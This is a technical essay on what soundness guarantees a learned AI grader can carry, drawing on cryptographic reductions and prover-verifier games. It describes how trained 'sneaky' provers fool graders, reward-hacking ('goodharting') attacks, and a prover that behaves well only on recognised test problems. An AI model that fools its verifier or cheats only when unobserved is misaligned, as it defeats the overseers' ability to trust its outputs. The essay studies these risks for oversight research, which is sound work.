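Rogaway observed that people who call a hash function collision-resistant mean that "no efficient algorithm known to man" finds a collision. Mathematicians have no standard way to write down such a statement about human knowledge, so Rogaway left it out of the theorem. The theorem instead gives an explicit procedure that turns any attack on a system built on the hash function into a collision.

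One example concerns digital signatures, which let anyone check that a message came from the holder of a secret key. Many schemes sign a short digest of a file because signing the whole file would be slow. Suppose somebody has a program *A* that requests signatures on files of its choice and then forges a signature on a new file. The procedure generates a key, runs *A*, signs the files it requests and keeps a list of them. If the forged file has the same digest as a file on the list, the two files are a collision. If the digest is new, *A* has forged a signature in the underlying scheme for short strings. *A*'s advantage is therefore at most the sum of the advantages of the resulting collision finder and the resulting forger for the short-string scheme.

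Rogaway's version of the theorem shows that anyone who has a good attack on the signature scheme can also get a collision. A conventional theorem would show only that if a good attack exists, then a good collision finder exists, which is trivially true because a good collision finder always exists. Under Rogaway's version, if nobody can find collisions or break the underlying scheme, then nobody can forge signatures on files, even though there are collision-finding programs that nobody knows how to write.

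Nobody has such a procedure for the maths grader, because nobody has identified a hard problem that an accepted wrong solution would help to solve. A developer can still borrow the approach by making a claim about known procedures, such as "these training methods, with these budgets, produced no prover that did better than this". The hard-coded program does not refute that claim, because none of those methods produced it.

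Bernstein and Lange propose a different repair, which keeps a formal definition. They count an attack only if a small program could produce it with limited computing resources. The program must not have room for the answer, so they consider the definition meaningful for hash functions only if the digests are around a megabyte long. They leave the case of 512-bit digests open. Their repair fails for the grader because any program that could train or run a language model has room for thousands of wrong solutions, which take up a few kilobytes each.

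### Drawing the problem at random

The hard-coded program depends on the adversary choosing the problem. If the referee draws the problem after the adversary has fixed its program, a stored solution helps only if it is for that problem.

In *One-Message Zero Knowledge and Non-Malleable Commitments*, Bitansky and Lin built a proof system in which a cheating program of size *S* can prove only a limited number of false statements, for example *S*², because it cannot compress false proofs much below their total length. They suggest that such a guarantee is useful when the prover does not fully control which statement it has to prove.

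Suppose a stored wrong solution takes one kilobyte. A one-gigabyte program can hold a million of them, enough to cover one draw in a million if the referee draws from a trillion possible problems. A limit on program size guards against stored solutions only if the pool is very large or the problems are new. It does not protect a fixed benchmark, because one wrong solution for each of the 17,503 contest problems that Shao and colleagues collected would fit in 18 megabytes, far less than a language model's weights.

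The calculation also assumes that each problem needs its own wrong solution. Bitansky and Lin had to build this property into their system by tying each puzzle solution to a single statement, because otherwise a cheater who solved one underlying puzzle could have proved every false statement. Training a grader does not guarantee this property. According to *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), some language models used as graders accepted the same few words of filler as a correct answer on more than half of the problems in each of several datasets, although a grader retrained to resist such filler accepted almost none. Against a grader that accepts such filler, a program a few bytes long has a high advantage no matter how the referee draws the problem.

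Drawing problems at random therefore restores the definition only for graders whose blind spots are specific to single problems. It also makes the claim about an average over the pool, so a rare problem on which the grader always fails hardly affects ε.

### A template for a bounded claim

A complete claim about a learned verifier could take this form:

*Take any prover that starts from [model and knowledge], comes from [attack procedures], uses at most [t] of further computation and [q] queries with [access], and makes [n] attempts per claim. The verifier accepts its false claims, drawn from [source], with probability at most [ε], according to [evidence].*

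The table fills in the template for the maths grader. The middle column describes attacks by Kirchner and colleagues on one of their larger graders, and the right-hand column is an invented example.

| Part of the claim | Attacks by Kirchner and colleagues | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | A model with about 1/100 of the prover's compute, from the second round of training onward | One named set of weights that accepts scores of 0.9 or more |
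| Starting model and knowledge | A GPT-4 family model, lightly trained on maths | A named model that solves 80% of the problems, with a list of published attacks in its instructions |
| Attack procedures | Reinforcement learning with three different rewards | Two named training methods |
| Further computation | Up to 8,000 training steps | 10²² operations |
| Access and queries | A score for every solution sampled in training | Scores but no weights, 10 million queries |
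| Attempts per problem | Average over sampled solutions | Writes 1,000 and submits the one with the highest score |
| Source of false claims | Wrong solutions to grade-school problems | Wrong solutions to new grade-school problems, drawn after the attack training ends |
| Result | No attack met the criterion for success | ε = 2%, after 10 acceptances on 1,000 problems with the more successful method |

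The middle column has no ε. For two of the rewards, Kirchner and colleagues counted an attack as successful when 95% of the prover's solutions were wrong and the wrong ones scored as high on average as a helpful prover's right ones. For the third, which rewarded only a high score, they required the share of right solutions to fall below 20%. These criteria suit their purpose of comparing how long different graders withstood attack. But a prover could fail to meet these criteria and still get some wrong solutions accepted, so "no successful attack in 8,000 steps" does not imply a small probability of false acceptance.

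In the invented example, the 2% figure allows for some sampling error above the measured 1%. It applies only to provers that the two named methods produce within the budget.

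## Reductions and the assumptions they rest on

A reduction is a procedure that turns any prover that fools the verifier into a solver of a problem believed to be hard. If nobody can solve the problem, nobody can fool the verifier, so the guarantee covers provers that no red team has tried. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, points out that for many public-key schemes, cryptographers can prove that an efficient attack would also solve a particular mathematical problem efficiently, but how hard that problem is remains an open question.

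### Two openings of a hash tree

A hash tree lets a prover commit to a long file and later reveal one piece of it without sending the rest. For a file with four blocks, *A*, *B*, *C* and *D*, the prover first hashes each block. It then hashes the digests of *A* and *B* together to get *u*, and those of *C* and *D* together to get *v*. Finally, it hashes *u* and *v* together and sends the result, called the root, to the verifier.

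To open the third position, the prover sends *C*, the digest of *D*, and *u*. The verifier hashes *C*, combines that digest with the digest of *D* to get *v*, combines *u* with *v*, and accepts if the result matches the root. For a file of 2³⁰ (about a billion) blocks, an opening contains one block and 30 digests.

Suppose a prover can open the third position in two ways, once as *C* with the digests *d* and *u*, and once as a different block *C′* with the digests *d′* and *u′*. The verifier would accept either. The reduction compares the two calculations from the root down:

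1. The verifier got the root by hashing the pair (*u*, *v*) in one case and (*u′*, *v′*) in the other. If the pairs differ, they are a collision.
2. If the pairs are the same, then *v* = *v′*. The verifier got these by hashing the digest of *C* with *d*, and the digest of *C′* with *d′*. If those two pairs differ, they are a collision.
3. If those pairs are also the same, then *C* and *C′* have the same digest. The blocks differ, so they are a collision.

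One of the three steps always finds a collision. The reduction uses only the two openings, so it works the same way whether they came from a person, a brute-force search or a language model trained on the literature on hash functions.

### What a reduction costs

If a prover takes time *t* and opens a position in two ways with probability ε, the collision finder succeeds with the same probability. For a file of 2³⁰ blocks, it takes time *t* plus 62 hash evaluations. Cryptographers call such a reduction tight because it adds little time and doesn't lower the probability of success. With 256-bit digests, a generic search that computes 2⁸⁰ digests finds a collision with probability about 2⁻⁹⁷. If no better method exists, a prover limited to the same amount of computation can open a position in two ways with at most about that probability.

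Other reductions lose more. Suppose a million customers each have their own randomly drawn hash function, and a prover wins by producing two openings for any one customer. The reduction has a single hash function to attack, which it assigns to a random customer. When the prover wins, there is a one in a million chance that it attacked that customer's function. The collision finder succeeds with probability ε/1,000,000, and the bound on ε rises from 2⁻⁹⁷ to about 2⁻⁷⁷. Making the digests 20 bits longer restores the original bound.

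The reduction for Kilian's full argument system loses even more security, because the prover answers only one set of questions and so never gives two openings of the same position. The reduction has to save the prover's state just after the prover sends the root, ask one set of questions, restore the state and ask another set. If the prover passes with probability ε, it passes both times with probability at least ε², so a bound of 2⁻⁹⁷ on passing both times bounds ε only by about 2⁻⁴⁸. Real reductions need more runs, since two sets of questions may have no position in common.

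A reduction may be loose because nobody has found the tight proof yet, even if no better attack exists. But a developer can rely only on the proven bound, and a learned verifier can't tolerate much loss in that bound. Losing a factor of 100 hardly matters if ε starts at 2⁻⁹⁷, but it raises the bound to 100% if ε starts at 1%, which would be a good result for a trained grader.

### Discrete logarithms behind a certified score

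The zkLLMPoT system of Liang and colleagues, which certifies a secret model's score on an auditor's test, has a reduction to the discrete logarithm problem. An elliptic curve gives a set of points and a rule for adding them. Multiplying a point *g* by a number *x* means adding *x* copies of *g* together, which a computer can do quickly even for enormous *x*. The discrete logarithm problem is to recover *x* from *g* and the result.

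To commit to a number *m*, the prover picks a random number *r* and sends *mg* + *rh*, where *g* and *h* are public points and nobody knows the *x* for which *h* = *xg*. If a prover can open one commitment both as *m* = 5 with *r* = 20 and as *m* = 9 with *r* = 18, then 5 + 20*x* = 9 + 18*x*, so *x* = 2. (The real calculation is modulo the number of points in the group.) Any prover with two different openings of the same commitment can find *x*, the discrete logarithm of *h*, this way. Liang and colleagues commit to a whole row of weights at once, using a different public point for each weight. Two openings then give an equation relating the points, with extra work proportional to the size of the table of weights.

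The rest of the proof traces a false score back through the network. Certifying one of the models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters takes between 1,166 and 1,926 separate checks. If the final score is false, then either the last check accepted a false statement or an earlier statement it depended on was false. This reasoning repeats back to the committed weights or the auditor's own texts, which the auditor can inspect directly. So a cheating prover must either pass some check by luck or open the commitment falsely.

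Even a prover with unlimited computing power has only a tiny chance of passing the checks by luck, so nearly all of the error comes from the commitment. Liang and colleagues get 127 bits by assuming 2⁻¹²⁸ for the discrete logarithm advantage and another 2⁻¹²⁸ for the proofs that open the commitments. The discrete logarithm advantage depends on the attacker's running time, which they don't state. The success rate of the best generic search against their group grows with the square of its running time, so 2⁻¹²⁸ fits an attacker limited to roughly 2⁶³ steps. An attacker with 2⁸⁰ steps would have an advantage of about 2⁻⁹⁵.

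If someone learned to solve discrete logarithms in this group, the bound would rise to 1 and the small error of the other checks would no longer help. The trainer could commit to one set of weights and answer with another. The public points are also known before the audit starts, so a cheater could begin the calculation months ahead. The model's weights would stay secret, though, because the commitment hides them no matter how much computing power the auditor has.

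### Assumptions that somebody could refute

In 2003 the cryptographer Moni Naor proposed classifying assumptions by how easily someone could show that they are false. An assumption is falsifiable if it can be stated as a game in which a referee can quickly issue a random challenge and check whether the attacker has won, so that anyone could post the challenge and offer a prize. For collision resistance, the referee draws a hash function, and the attacker wins by returning two different files with the same digest. For discrete logarithms, the referee picks a secret *x*, sends *xg*, and compares the attacker's answer with *x*.

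A successful attack on a falsifiable assumption would be easy to recognise, so years of failed attempts are evidence that the assumption is true, though it may still be false. Some argument systems lack this kind of evidence. Craig Gentry and Daniel Wichs showed in 2011 that standard proof techniques cannot base the soundness of the most general kind of short, single-message argument on any falsifiable assumption.

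The soundness of a maths grader is a poor subject for a challenge of this kind. The referee can run the grader quickly but must also decide whether the attacker's solution is wrong, which takes experts for olympiad proofs. Developers most want scalable oversight for problems that are beyond the experts. On those problems nobody could tell that an attacker had won, so a long period without a winner would be very weak evidence that the grader is sound.

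### The exponential time hypothesis

Several well-known assumptions changed status in late 2026. The most famous was the exponential time hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT. The input to 3-SAT is a set of *n* true-or-false variables and a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables, and the question is whether all the conditions can hold at once. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. An algorithm from 1985 takes about 1.618ⁿ, according to *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026). The hypothesis was that, for some fixed *c* above zero, every algorithm needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps on the hardest inputs.

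AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic independently proved the exponential time hypothesis false in October. Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal research model found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. Anthropic has also formalised the result in Lean. OpenAI announced its own proof on 26 October. Whether 3-SAT has a polynomial-time algorithm (the P versus NP question) is still open.

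Cook quotes Shiva Kintali's simplified version of the result. For any ε above zero, some algorithm solves 3-SAT in about 2^(ε*n) steps multiplied by a factor that depends on ε and can be astronomically large.

In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated how large an input must be before OpenAI's algorithm does more than try every combination. The version that achieves the paper's main bound is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (a clause is one of the conditions the variables must satisfy). For the version in the main text, the threshold is 2^(10¹⁰) variables. The observable universe contains roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms, so no computer will ever store an input on which the algorithm improves on exhaustive search.

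Theorems of the form "if the hypothesis is true, this problem has no fast algorithm" are still valid, but the hypothesis is false, so they no longer give any reason to believe the conclusion. Attackers gained nothing usable from OpenAI's algorithm. An attacker could write the search for a SHA-256 collision as a 3-SAT problem with perhaps a few hundred thousand variables, but at that size the algorithm would try every combination, which is far slower than the generic collision search.

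### Elliptic curves and the NSA's advisory

The next result was more relevant to deployed systems. *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, a news item by kjfriedo on the Czech site Root.cz, describes a preprint by researchers in Bochum that builds on the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis. The preprint gives an algorithm for ordinary computers that solves discrete logarithms on elliptic curves over a *b*-bit prime field in expected time 2^O(*b*/(log *b*)^¼). The best earlier general methods took about 2^(*b*/2) steps, or 2¹²⁸ for P-256, a widely used 256-bit curve.

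The *O* in the new formula hides an unstated constant that affects how fast the method is in practice. If the constant were 1 and the logarithm were to base 2, the new method would take about 2¹⁵² steps for *b* = 256, which is slower than the old one, and would be faster only above 65,536 bits. A smaller constant would lower that threshold. The preprint gives no concrete step count for P-256, and according to kjfriedo nobody has publicly recovered a private key. A later paper from Zhejiang University describes a version that uses no randomness, but it depends on a construction that OpenAI has not yet described.

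On 2 December the NSA, the US signals-intelligence agency, urged operators of classified systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The agency disclosed in a press release that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting "the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use", but did not name the systems. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other US government offices judged that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

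The NSA's technical advisory gives operators examples of algorithms to look for in their systems. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) quotes the list, which includes elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521, and pairing-based cryptography (which needs curves with a special extra operation). The list does not include RSA, an older public-key system, or any hash function.

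Everything more specific is inference or rumour. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, concludes from the list that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst is less sure because the NSA had already specified P-384 and RSA with keys of at least 3,072 bits in earlier guidance, and so might have published the same list without any new attack. Garrett (2026) adds in *What do we do with keys?* that the agency typically recommends only one algorithm from each broad family, so leaving one out does not by itself mean that it is insecure.

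Even people who claim some knowledge of the discovery disagree about whether it affects RSA. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who said that the company had received a briefing and that people should assume the problem covers both RSA and elliptic curves. Three days after the advisory, Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, passed on a rumour that RSA is unaffected but that a new algorithm lowers the security of an *N*-bit curve from *N*/2 bits to *N*/3. A 256-bit curve would then provide about 85 bits of security, and Cook estimates that an attack at that level would cost between $10 million and $1 billion.

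This matters for zkLLMPoT because it uses the pairing-friendly curve BLS12-381. The group containing its commitments has an order of about 255 bits. The Bochum algorithm covers curves over prime fields in general, including this one. If the rumour is true and applies to the size of the group, the 127 bits of security that Liang and colleagues calculated would fall to about 85. Their proof would still be correct, since it only shows that cheating is about as hard as the discrete logarithm problem.

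### Which assumptions the new results affect

Some argument systems use lattice problems, which involve finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids and which cryptographers expect to withstand quantum computers. On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum attack on structured lattices, whose extra algebraic regularity makes cryptography more efficient. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by cryptographers whom Anthropic had briefed, explains that security would grow much more slowly with lattice size than people had believed. But at the sizes in current US standards, the attack needs far more computation than the best earlier ones. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the theory behind them. NIST (2026), the US standards body, remains confident in its post-quantum standards.

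| Assumption | Where it is used | Change in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 collisions are hard to find | Hash trees | None of these results weakens it |
| Discrete logarithms on curves of about 256 bits are hard | Commitments like those in zkLLMPoT | A faster algorithm for very large sizes, with no published cost at 256 bits |
| Structured lattice problems are hard | Some post-quantum arguments | A quantum attack that is faster only at very large sizes |
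| Unstructured lattice problems are hard | Some post-quantum arguments | Better theoretical support |
| 3-SAT takes exponential time | Lower bounds in complexity theory | False, though OpenAI's algorithm has no practical use |

Statistical soundness needs no hardness assumption, so it is not in the table. Guan and colleagues cite the October results when they question whether AI oversight should depend on such assumptions, and their protocol avoids cryptography by rewinding the prover.

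### A measured inability as the assumption

The soundness of a learned verifier does not rest on a computationally hard problem. Cryptographers know how to use such a problem to plant an undetectable backdoor in a network, but there the hardness protects the attacker. A developer who wants a reduction for a learned verifier could try to base it on a claim about model capability instead, such as "no model in this class can do X".

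The reduction works, for example, when a developer tests the deployed prover itself and worries that it behaves well only on test problems. Let *a* be the share of test problems on which the prover gets a wrong solution accepted, and let *b* be the same share for real problems. Anyone can turn this prover into a detector of real problems by giving it a problem and having an expert check its solution. The detector guesses "real" if the grader accepted a wrong solution, and "test" otherwise.

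The detector answers "real" for a share *b* of the real problems and a share *a* of the test problems, so its advantage at telling them apart is *b* − *a*. If no detector has an advantage above δ, then *b* is at most *a* + δ. For example, if the false acceptance rate is 1% in testing and δ = 4%, the rate is at most 5% in use. The reduction is tight and applies to any prover, including one that cheats only when it recognises a real problem.

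The developer still needs evidence for δ. One test is to give models an even mixture of real and test problems and ask them which are which. An advantage of 4% corresponds to 52% accuracy, and measuring accuracy with a standard error of half a percentage point takes about 10,000 problems.

That test measures something narrower than the reduction requires. The developer has measured how well a model alone answers a question, but the detector in the argument contains the prover, the grader and an expert who may spend a day on each solution. Cryptography avoids this difficulty because an efficient program with a little extra work added is still efficient. A model working with an expert, however, no longer belongs to the class "models of this size", so the claim has to cover these larger combinations as well.

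A model may also be able to tell the problems apart without revealing it when asked, or may need further training before the ability shows. The testers therefore have to try hard to elicit the ability, and if they don't find it, they have again shown only that a limited team failed using particular methods. The assumption moves the original difficulty to a different task, which can still help because the new task is easier to study: the referee knows where each problem came from. The assumption is falsifiable in Naor's sense even where the soundness of the grader is not.

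The choice of X matters too. The assumption "No model can write a wrong solution that this grader accepts" has a perfect reduction, but it only restates the soundness claim. A useful X would be a task that other people study for their own reasons, with an automatic referee and a public challenge in which outsiders are free to retrain the models. Ideally, it would also have a security parameter.

Even with all this, the claim would be far less tested than a well-studied hard problem. Cryptographers proposed using elliptic curves in 1985, and for four decades anyone who broke them could have expected fame. A claim about a new model may have had only a few weeks of testing, mostly by the company that wants it to be true. Because developers are working to make the next model more capable, the claim would need fresh tests for each new model, and also for each new way of using an old one.

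The events of 2026 weaken this comparison a little, because they show that a problem can be weakened unexpectedly even after long study. But a reduction still identifies which systems depend on the weakened problem, and their designers can use the amount of computation a concrete attack requires to work out how much larger the keys must be. If a capability claim about a grader failed, the grader's developer would usually have no similar parameter to increase.

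### Reductions between provers

The other candidate compares the provers directly instead of relying on a hard problem. It assumes that for every deployed prover built with a budget of *t*, the red team can build one with a budget of at most *ct* that fools the verifier at least 1/*L* times as often. Then, if the best prover the red team can build with a budget of *ct* fools the verifier at a rate *e*, no deployed prover built with a budget of *t* does so at a rate above *Le*. With *L* = 5 and *e* = 0.2%, the bound is 1%. With *c* = 3, a red team facing a prover that took 10²⁵ operations to train would need 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

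The conclusion holds only if the red team finds the imitator. If a suitable prover exists within the budget but the red team's training method misses it, the measured rate will be too low and the bound will be wrong. The hash-tree reduction does not have this gap, because its three steps always produce the collision.

Developers also want this reduction when the deployed prover is stronger than any the red team can run, so an imitator that needs three times the deployed prover's resources doesn't help. For the reduction to be useful in that case, *c* would have to be well below 1. That is conceivable, because the imitator has to match the deployed prover only at fooling one verifier.

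A red team could try to reproduce the stronger model's wrong solutions by training a small model on its outputs. That requires examples of the wrong solutions the deployed prover would use, and a prover that behaves well during testing doesn't supply any. The red team could also sample from a weaker model until it writes the same solution as the stronger one. Suppose the stronger model reliably writes a particular convincing wrong solution of 1,000 tokens, and the weaker model gives each token 98% of the probability that the stronger one does. The weaker model then produces the whole solution with about 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰ times the stronger model's probability, so the red team needs around 600 million times as many attempts. A small difference per token can therefore become enormous over a long argument, although this example overstates the number of attempts needed if many different wrong solutions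 would fool the grader.

A developer could estimate *c* and *L* from past models by measuring how much extra computation an older red team would have needed to match each newer prover. In Milikic and colleagues' experiment with a learned stand-in for Lean, the best evaluator's false acceptance rate rose by a factor of 1.6 as the prover trained. If a red team's results had matched the earlier prover's, *L* would have had to be at least 1.6 to cover the later one. But the experiment covers only one pair of provers and one evaluator, while the claim is about every deployed prover. Nobody has proved a bound on the next ratio, and no outside community is trying to find a prover that breaks the pattern.

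The red team probably needs the fewest extra resources when it can start from the deployed prover's own weights, since it then doesn't have to reproduce the knowledge already in them. It still has to find training that makes the model use that knowledge to fool the verifier.

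## Soundness against provers of the same model class

A red team that starts from the deployed prover's weights attacks with a model closely related to the one the verifier will face. Kirchner and colleagues included a similar idea in their definition of soundness. It requires the grader to reject every wrong solution from any prover in the helpful prover's model family, but doesn't cover provers outside that family.

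### From a chosen class to a model family

The definition builds on Anil and colleagues, who in 2021 turned interactive proofs into a game between neural networks. Their prover always argues for "yes". Their verifier *v* is sound if, for every prover *p* in a chosen class and every input *x*,

*v*(*x*, *p*(*x*)) = 1 only if the correct answer for *x* is "yes".

They also describe this as a guarantee of perfect precision, meaning that every "yes" verdict is right. They leave the choice of class open. To match the usual definition in complexity theory, they suggest a class that contains every possible mapping from inputs to messages.

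Kirchner and colleagues moved from yes-or-no questions to maths solutions and chose a narrower class. Let *H* be the helpful prover's model family, and let the grader's score *v* run from 0 to 1. The grader is sound if, for every prover π′ in *H* and every problem *x*,

*v*(*x*, π′(*x*)) = 0 whenever π′(*x*) is a wrong solution.

Completeness requires the helpful prover to solve every problem and the grader to give each of its solutions a score of 1. Only the final answer determines whether a solution is right.

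The purpose of restricting the class of provers is to learn whether one intelligent system can trust another of a certain size and architecture, trained with certain algorithms. The grader therefore only has to be sound against the kind of model that people will take answers from.

How many provers this excludes depends on how the family is defined. Defining it by size and architecture alone excludes almost nothing, because a large language model with suitable weights can output practically any short text. So if the grader accepts some wrong solution, some setting of the weights produces it, which is the hard-coding problem again. If *H* contains every setting of the weights, soundness against *H* is practically the same as soundness against every prover.

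The definition of the family must therefore rely mainly on the training algorithm to exclude provers. But the same algorithm can produce very different provers depending on the reward, the data and the number of steps, and a developer could use it to teach the model one particular wrong solution. To exclude such a prover, the definition would need limits like those in the template for a bounded claim. A successor with ten times the training compute belongs to a different family, so the old claim does not cover it.

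### A game in which the verifier moves first

Both papers connect soundness to a Stackelberg equilibrium. In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first, anticipating that the other, the follower, will play its best response. A verifier that leads therefore has to judge each possible rule by how well the rule does against the prover that exploits it best.

Anil and colleagues compared eight versions of their game, which differ in who commits first and when the players learn the problem. Equilibrium guarantees a complete and sound verifier only in the two versions where the verifier commits first and the players learn the problem afterwards. A verifier that learns the problem before choosing its rule can adopt "always say yes" or "always say no", whichever is right for that problem, without checking anything. If the prover commits first, the verifier can exploit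 whatever the prover's messages reveal, so the prover does best by revealing nothing. If both commit at once, the game can settle on a verifier that ignores all messages, because neither player gains by changing strategy alone.

Other protocols need a different leader. In the debate protocol of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the prover leads and a second AI, the estimator, follows. The prover must be fixed first because the soundness proof builds the estimator by playing the prover against itself many times.

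Kirchner and colleagues prove a theorem for the game in which the verifier moves first. One prover plays two roles, helpful and "sneaky". Correct solutions fit the helpful role, and incorrect ones fit the sneaky role. The prover's reward must be higher for any solution that fits its role than for any that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, it must increase with the verifier's score. The verifier's payoff depends on how accurately it scores an even mixture of helpful and sneaky solutions. If *H* contains every deterministic mapping from problems to solutions, a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium exists exactly when completeness and soundness hold for its verifier and helpful prover.

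The proof of soundness is by contradiction. Suppose the game is in equilibrium, but the verifier gives a positive score to some wrong solution *z* of a problem *x*. In equilibrium the verifier makes no mistakes on the solutions that the two roles actually submit, so the sneaky prover's current solution to *x* is either wrong with a score of 0 or right with a score of 1. Either way, the sneaky prover would earn more by submitting *z* for *x* and leaving its other solutions unchanged. It was therefore not playing its best response, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

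Conversely, suppose completeness and soundness hold. The verifier then scores every submitted solution correctly, the helpful prover earns the maximum, and the sneaky prover can't do better because every wrong solution scores 0. No player can gain by changing strategy, so the game is in equilibrium.

### Why trained networks fall outside the theorem

The proof assumes the prover can change its solution to one problem without changing the others. A neural network usually can't do this, because the same weights produce all its solutions.

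Suppose there are two equally common problems, and the sneaky prover can write in only two styles. In style A it gets both problems wrong, and the verifier rejects both solutions. In style B it gets the first problem wrong, which the verifier accepts, and the second right. The prover earns nothing for a correct solution, because its role is to give wrong ones. For a wrong solution it earns 2 plus the verifier's score, which is 1 if the verifier accepts and 0 if it rejects. Style A earns an average of 2. Style B earns 3 on the first problem and 0 on the second, an average of 1.5, so the prover chooses style A.

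The verifier makes no mistakes against style A. If the helpful prover also does its job, the game is in equilibrium, yet the verifier would accept style B's wrong solution to the first problem. A prover that could use style B on the first problem and style A on the second would earn 2.5 and expose the flaw. Equilibrium therefore no longer implies soundness when the family of provers is restricted, even against that same family.

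The proof also assumes that the verifier can reach zero loss. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, prove a similar theorem in which the verifier that achieves this is a perfect classifier of solutions. As with Anil and colleagues' theorem, a weak verifier may have no such rule available. It could then end up with a rule that accepts some wrong solutions, because every alternative would cause more errors elsewhere. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, point out that for many classification problems no strategy is perfectly complete and sound if the prover can send only a short message.

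Kirchner and colleagues also acknowledge that language models are probabilistic and can represent only some of the possible mappings, and that nobody can guarantee finding a Stackelberg equilibrium efficiently with neural networks. They train the grader and the prover in turn, hoping to get close to a local equilibrium, where neither can improve by a small change. Each new grader learns from solutions that earlier provers wrote, whereas a Stackelberg leader would have to prepare for the next prover's response.

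Wäldchen and colleagues replace perfect play with a comparison between two provers. Their verifier, Arthur, classifies an image after seeing only a small part of it. A helpful prover, Merlin, chooses parts to lead Arthur to the right class, and an adversarial prover, Morgana, chooses parts to mislead him. Arthur doesn't know which prover chose the part, and he may answer "don't know".

Suppose the images show boats and islands, and both kinds contain sea and sky equally often. Merlin and Arthur could agree on a code in which sea means boat and sky means island. Arthur would then be right every time, although neither sea nor sky is evidence of what the image shows. Morgana can break the code by showing Arthur the sky in a picture of a boat, but only if she can find the sky.

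Wäldchen and colleagues measure how often Merlin succeeds and how often Morgana fails, and derive from this how much Merlin's choices reveal about the class. The result depends on how features are correlated within each class and on Morgana being strong enough relative to Merlin, though she need not be the strongest possible adversary. Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Concept Verifier*, extend the method to more complex images and acknowledge that neither the feature correlation nor Morgana's relative strength can in general be estimated from data. A developer therefore still has to assume something about the adversary's strength that the test results don't establish.

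### Training in rounds

Kirchner and colleagues added 100,000 synthetic problems to a public set of grade-school maths problems. They trained the provers on one half of the data and the graders on the other.

In each round of *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI first trained the grader on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds. It then trained the prover against this grader by reinforcement learning, randomly instructing it to be helpful or sneaky. Both models restarted from their original weights each round, and only the grader's training data changed. As the paper explains, a trick that worked in one round became a training example for the next grader, so the prover had to find another.

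In an example from OpenAI, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The right answer for the father's age is 45. In round 1 the sneaky prover wrote that 5 times 9 is 36. In round 3 its arithmetic was correct, but it made Shawna five times as old as Aliya and got 75.

The size of the grader affected whether the rounds helped. Kirchner and colleagues measured size by pretraining compute relative to the prover. Training went similarly for graders between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's size. With a grader one ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and the provers wrote repetitive nonsense.

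Graders as large as the prover did not become more robust over successive rounds of training. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a grader that resembles it, but they can't rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause. If they are right, a developer can't rely on repeated training to make a grader robust when it is only as capable as the prover.

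### Attacks with three rewards

The helpful and sneaky provers shared weights during training. If the sneaky prover needed more steps in later rounds, the cause might have been this sharing and not a better grader. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained separate, sneaky-only provers against graders from five rounds, using three rewards:

- **Signed relative convincingness**, the reward from the main training, compares each solution's score with the average for the same problem. A wrong solution that scores above average earns the difference, and a right one loses it. Every solution that scores below average gets −1.
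- **Correctness-gated convincingness** gives a wrong solution the grader's score and a right solution a fixed −2.
- **Goodharting** pays the grader's score and ignores whether the solution is right. The name refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it.

Only the second reward meets the theorem's two conditions, apart from differences in the range of scores. The first violates them because its penalty is flat, and the third rewards right and wrong solutions equally.

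None of the three attacks found an exploit within 8,000 steps for graders of relative size 10⁻² from rounds after round 0. The first and third attacks could still exploit graders of size 10⁻³ until round 4. Larger graders and those from later rounds generally took more steps to exploit.

Kirchner and colleagues write that "the test attacks we perform are far from complete". They add that a fuller evaluation would include common attacks from research on adversarial examples, with and without access to the grader's weights.

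Other results in the paper show that robustness depended on the kind of attack. In one variant, graders were trained in rounds against provers with the goodharting reward, then attacked by provers with the other two rewards. The number of steps to an exploit rose over the rounds in some cases but not others.

Training in rounds with the correctness-gated reward also worked poorly, and the sneaky prover needed fewer steps in round 3 than in round 1. Kirchner and colleagues think the helpful and sneaky provers quickly developed different styles. Even a very small model could tell their solutions apart almost perfectly, so a grader could do well in training by recognising which prover wrote a solution, without checking the maths. With the first reward, the same kind of small model was close to chance at telling them apart by the last round.

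Anil and colleagues had worried about such a "tell", and ran tests with frozen verifiers to try to remove it. On the plus-sign task, the verifier's precision was 1.0 against a prover that had trained further and 0.99 against directly optimised messages. A verifier trained only with a cooperative prover had a precision of 0 in both tests. They hoped that such a protocol would also hold against provers more capable than those in training, but acknowledged that there could still be false proofs that are just hard to find.

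### Three meanings of soundness

Kirchner and colleagues use "soundness" in three ways. Their formal definition covers every prover in the family and every problem, so a single accepted wrong solution refutes it. They consider this impractical for neural networks, so they relax it to require only that the grader rarely accept wrong solutions from attackers with limited optimisation. In the experiments, they mostly compare graders by how many steps an attack needs to find an exploit, and describe soundness as increasing when attacks need more steps.

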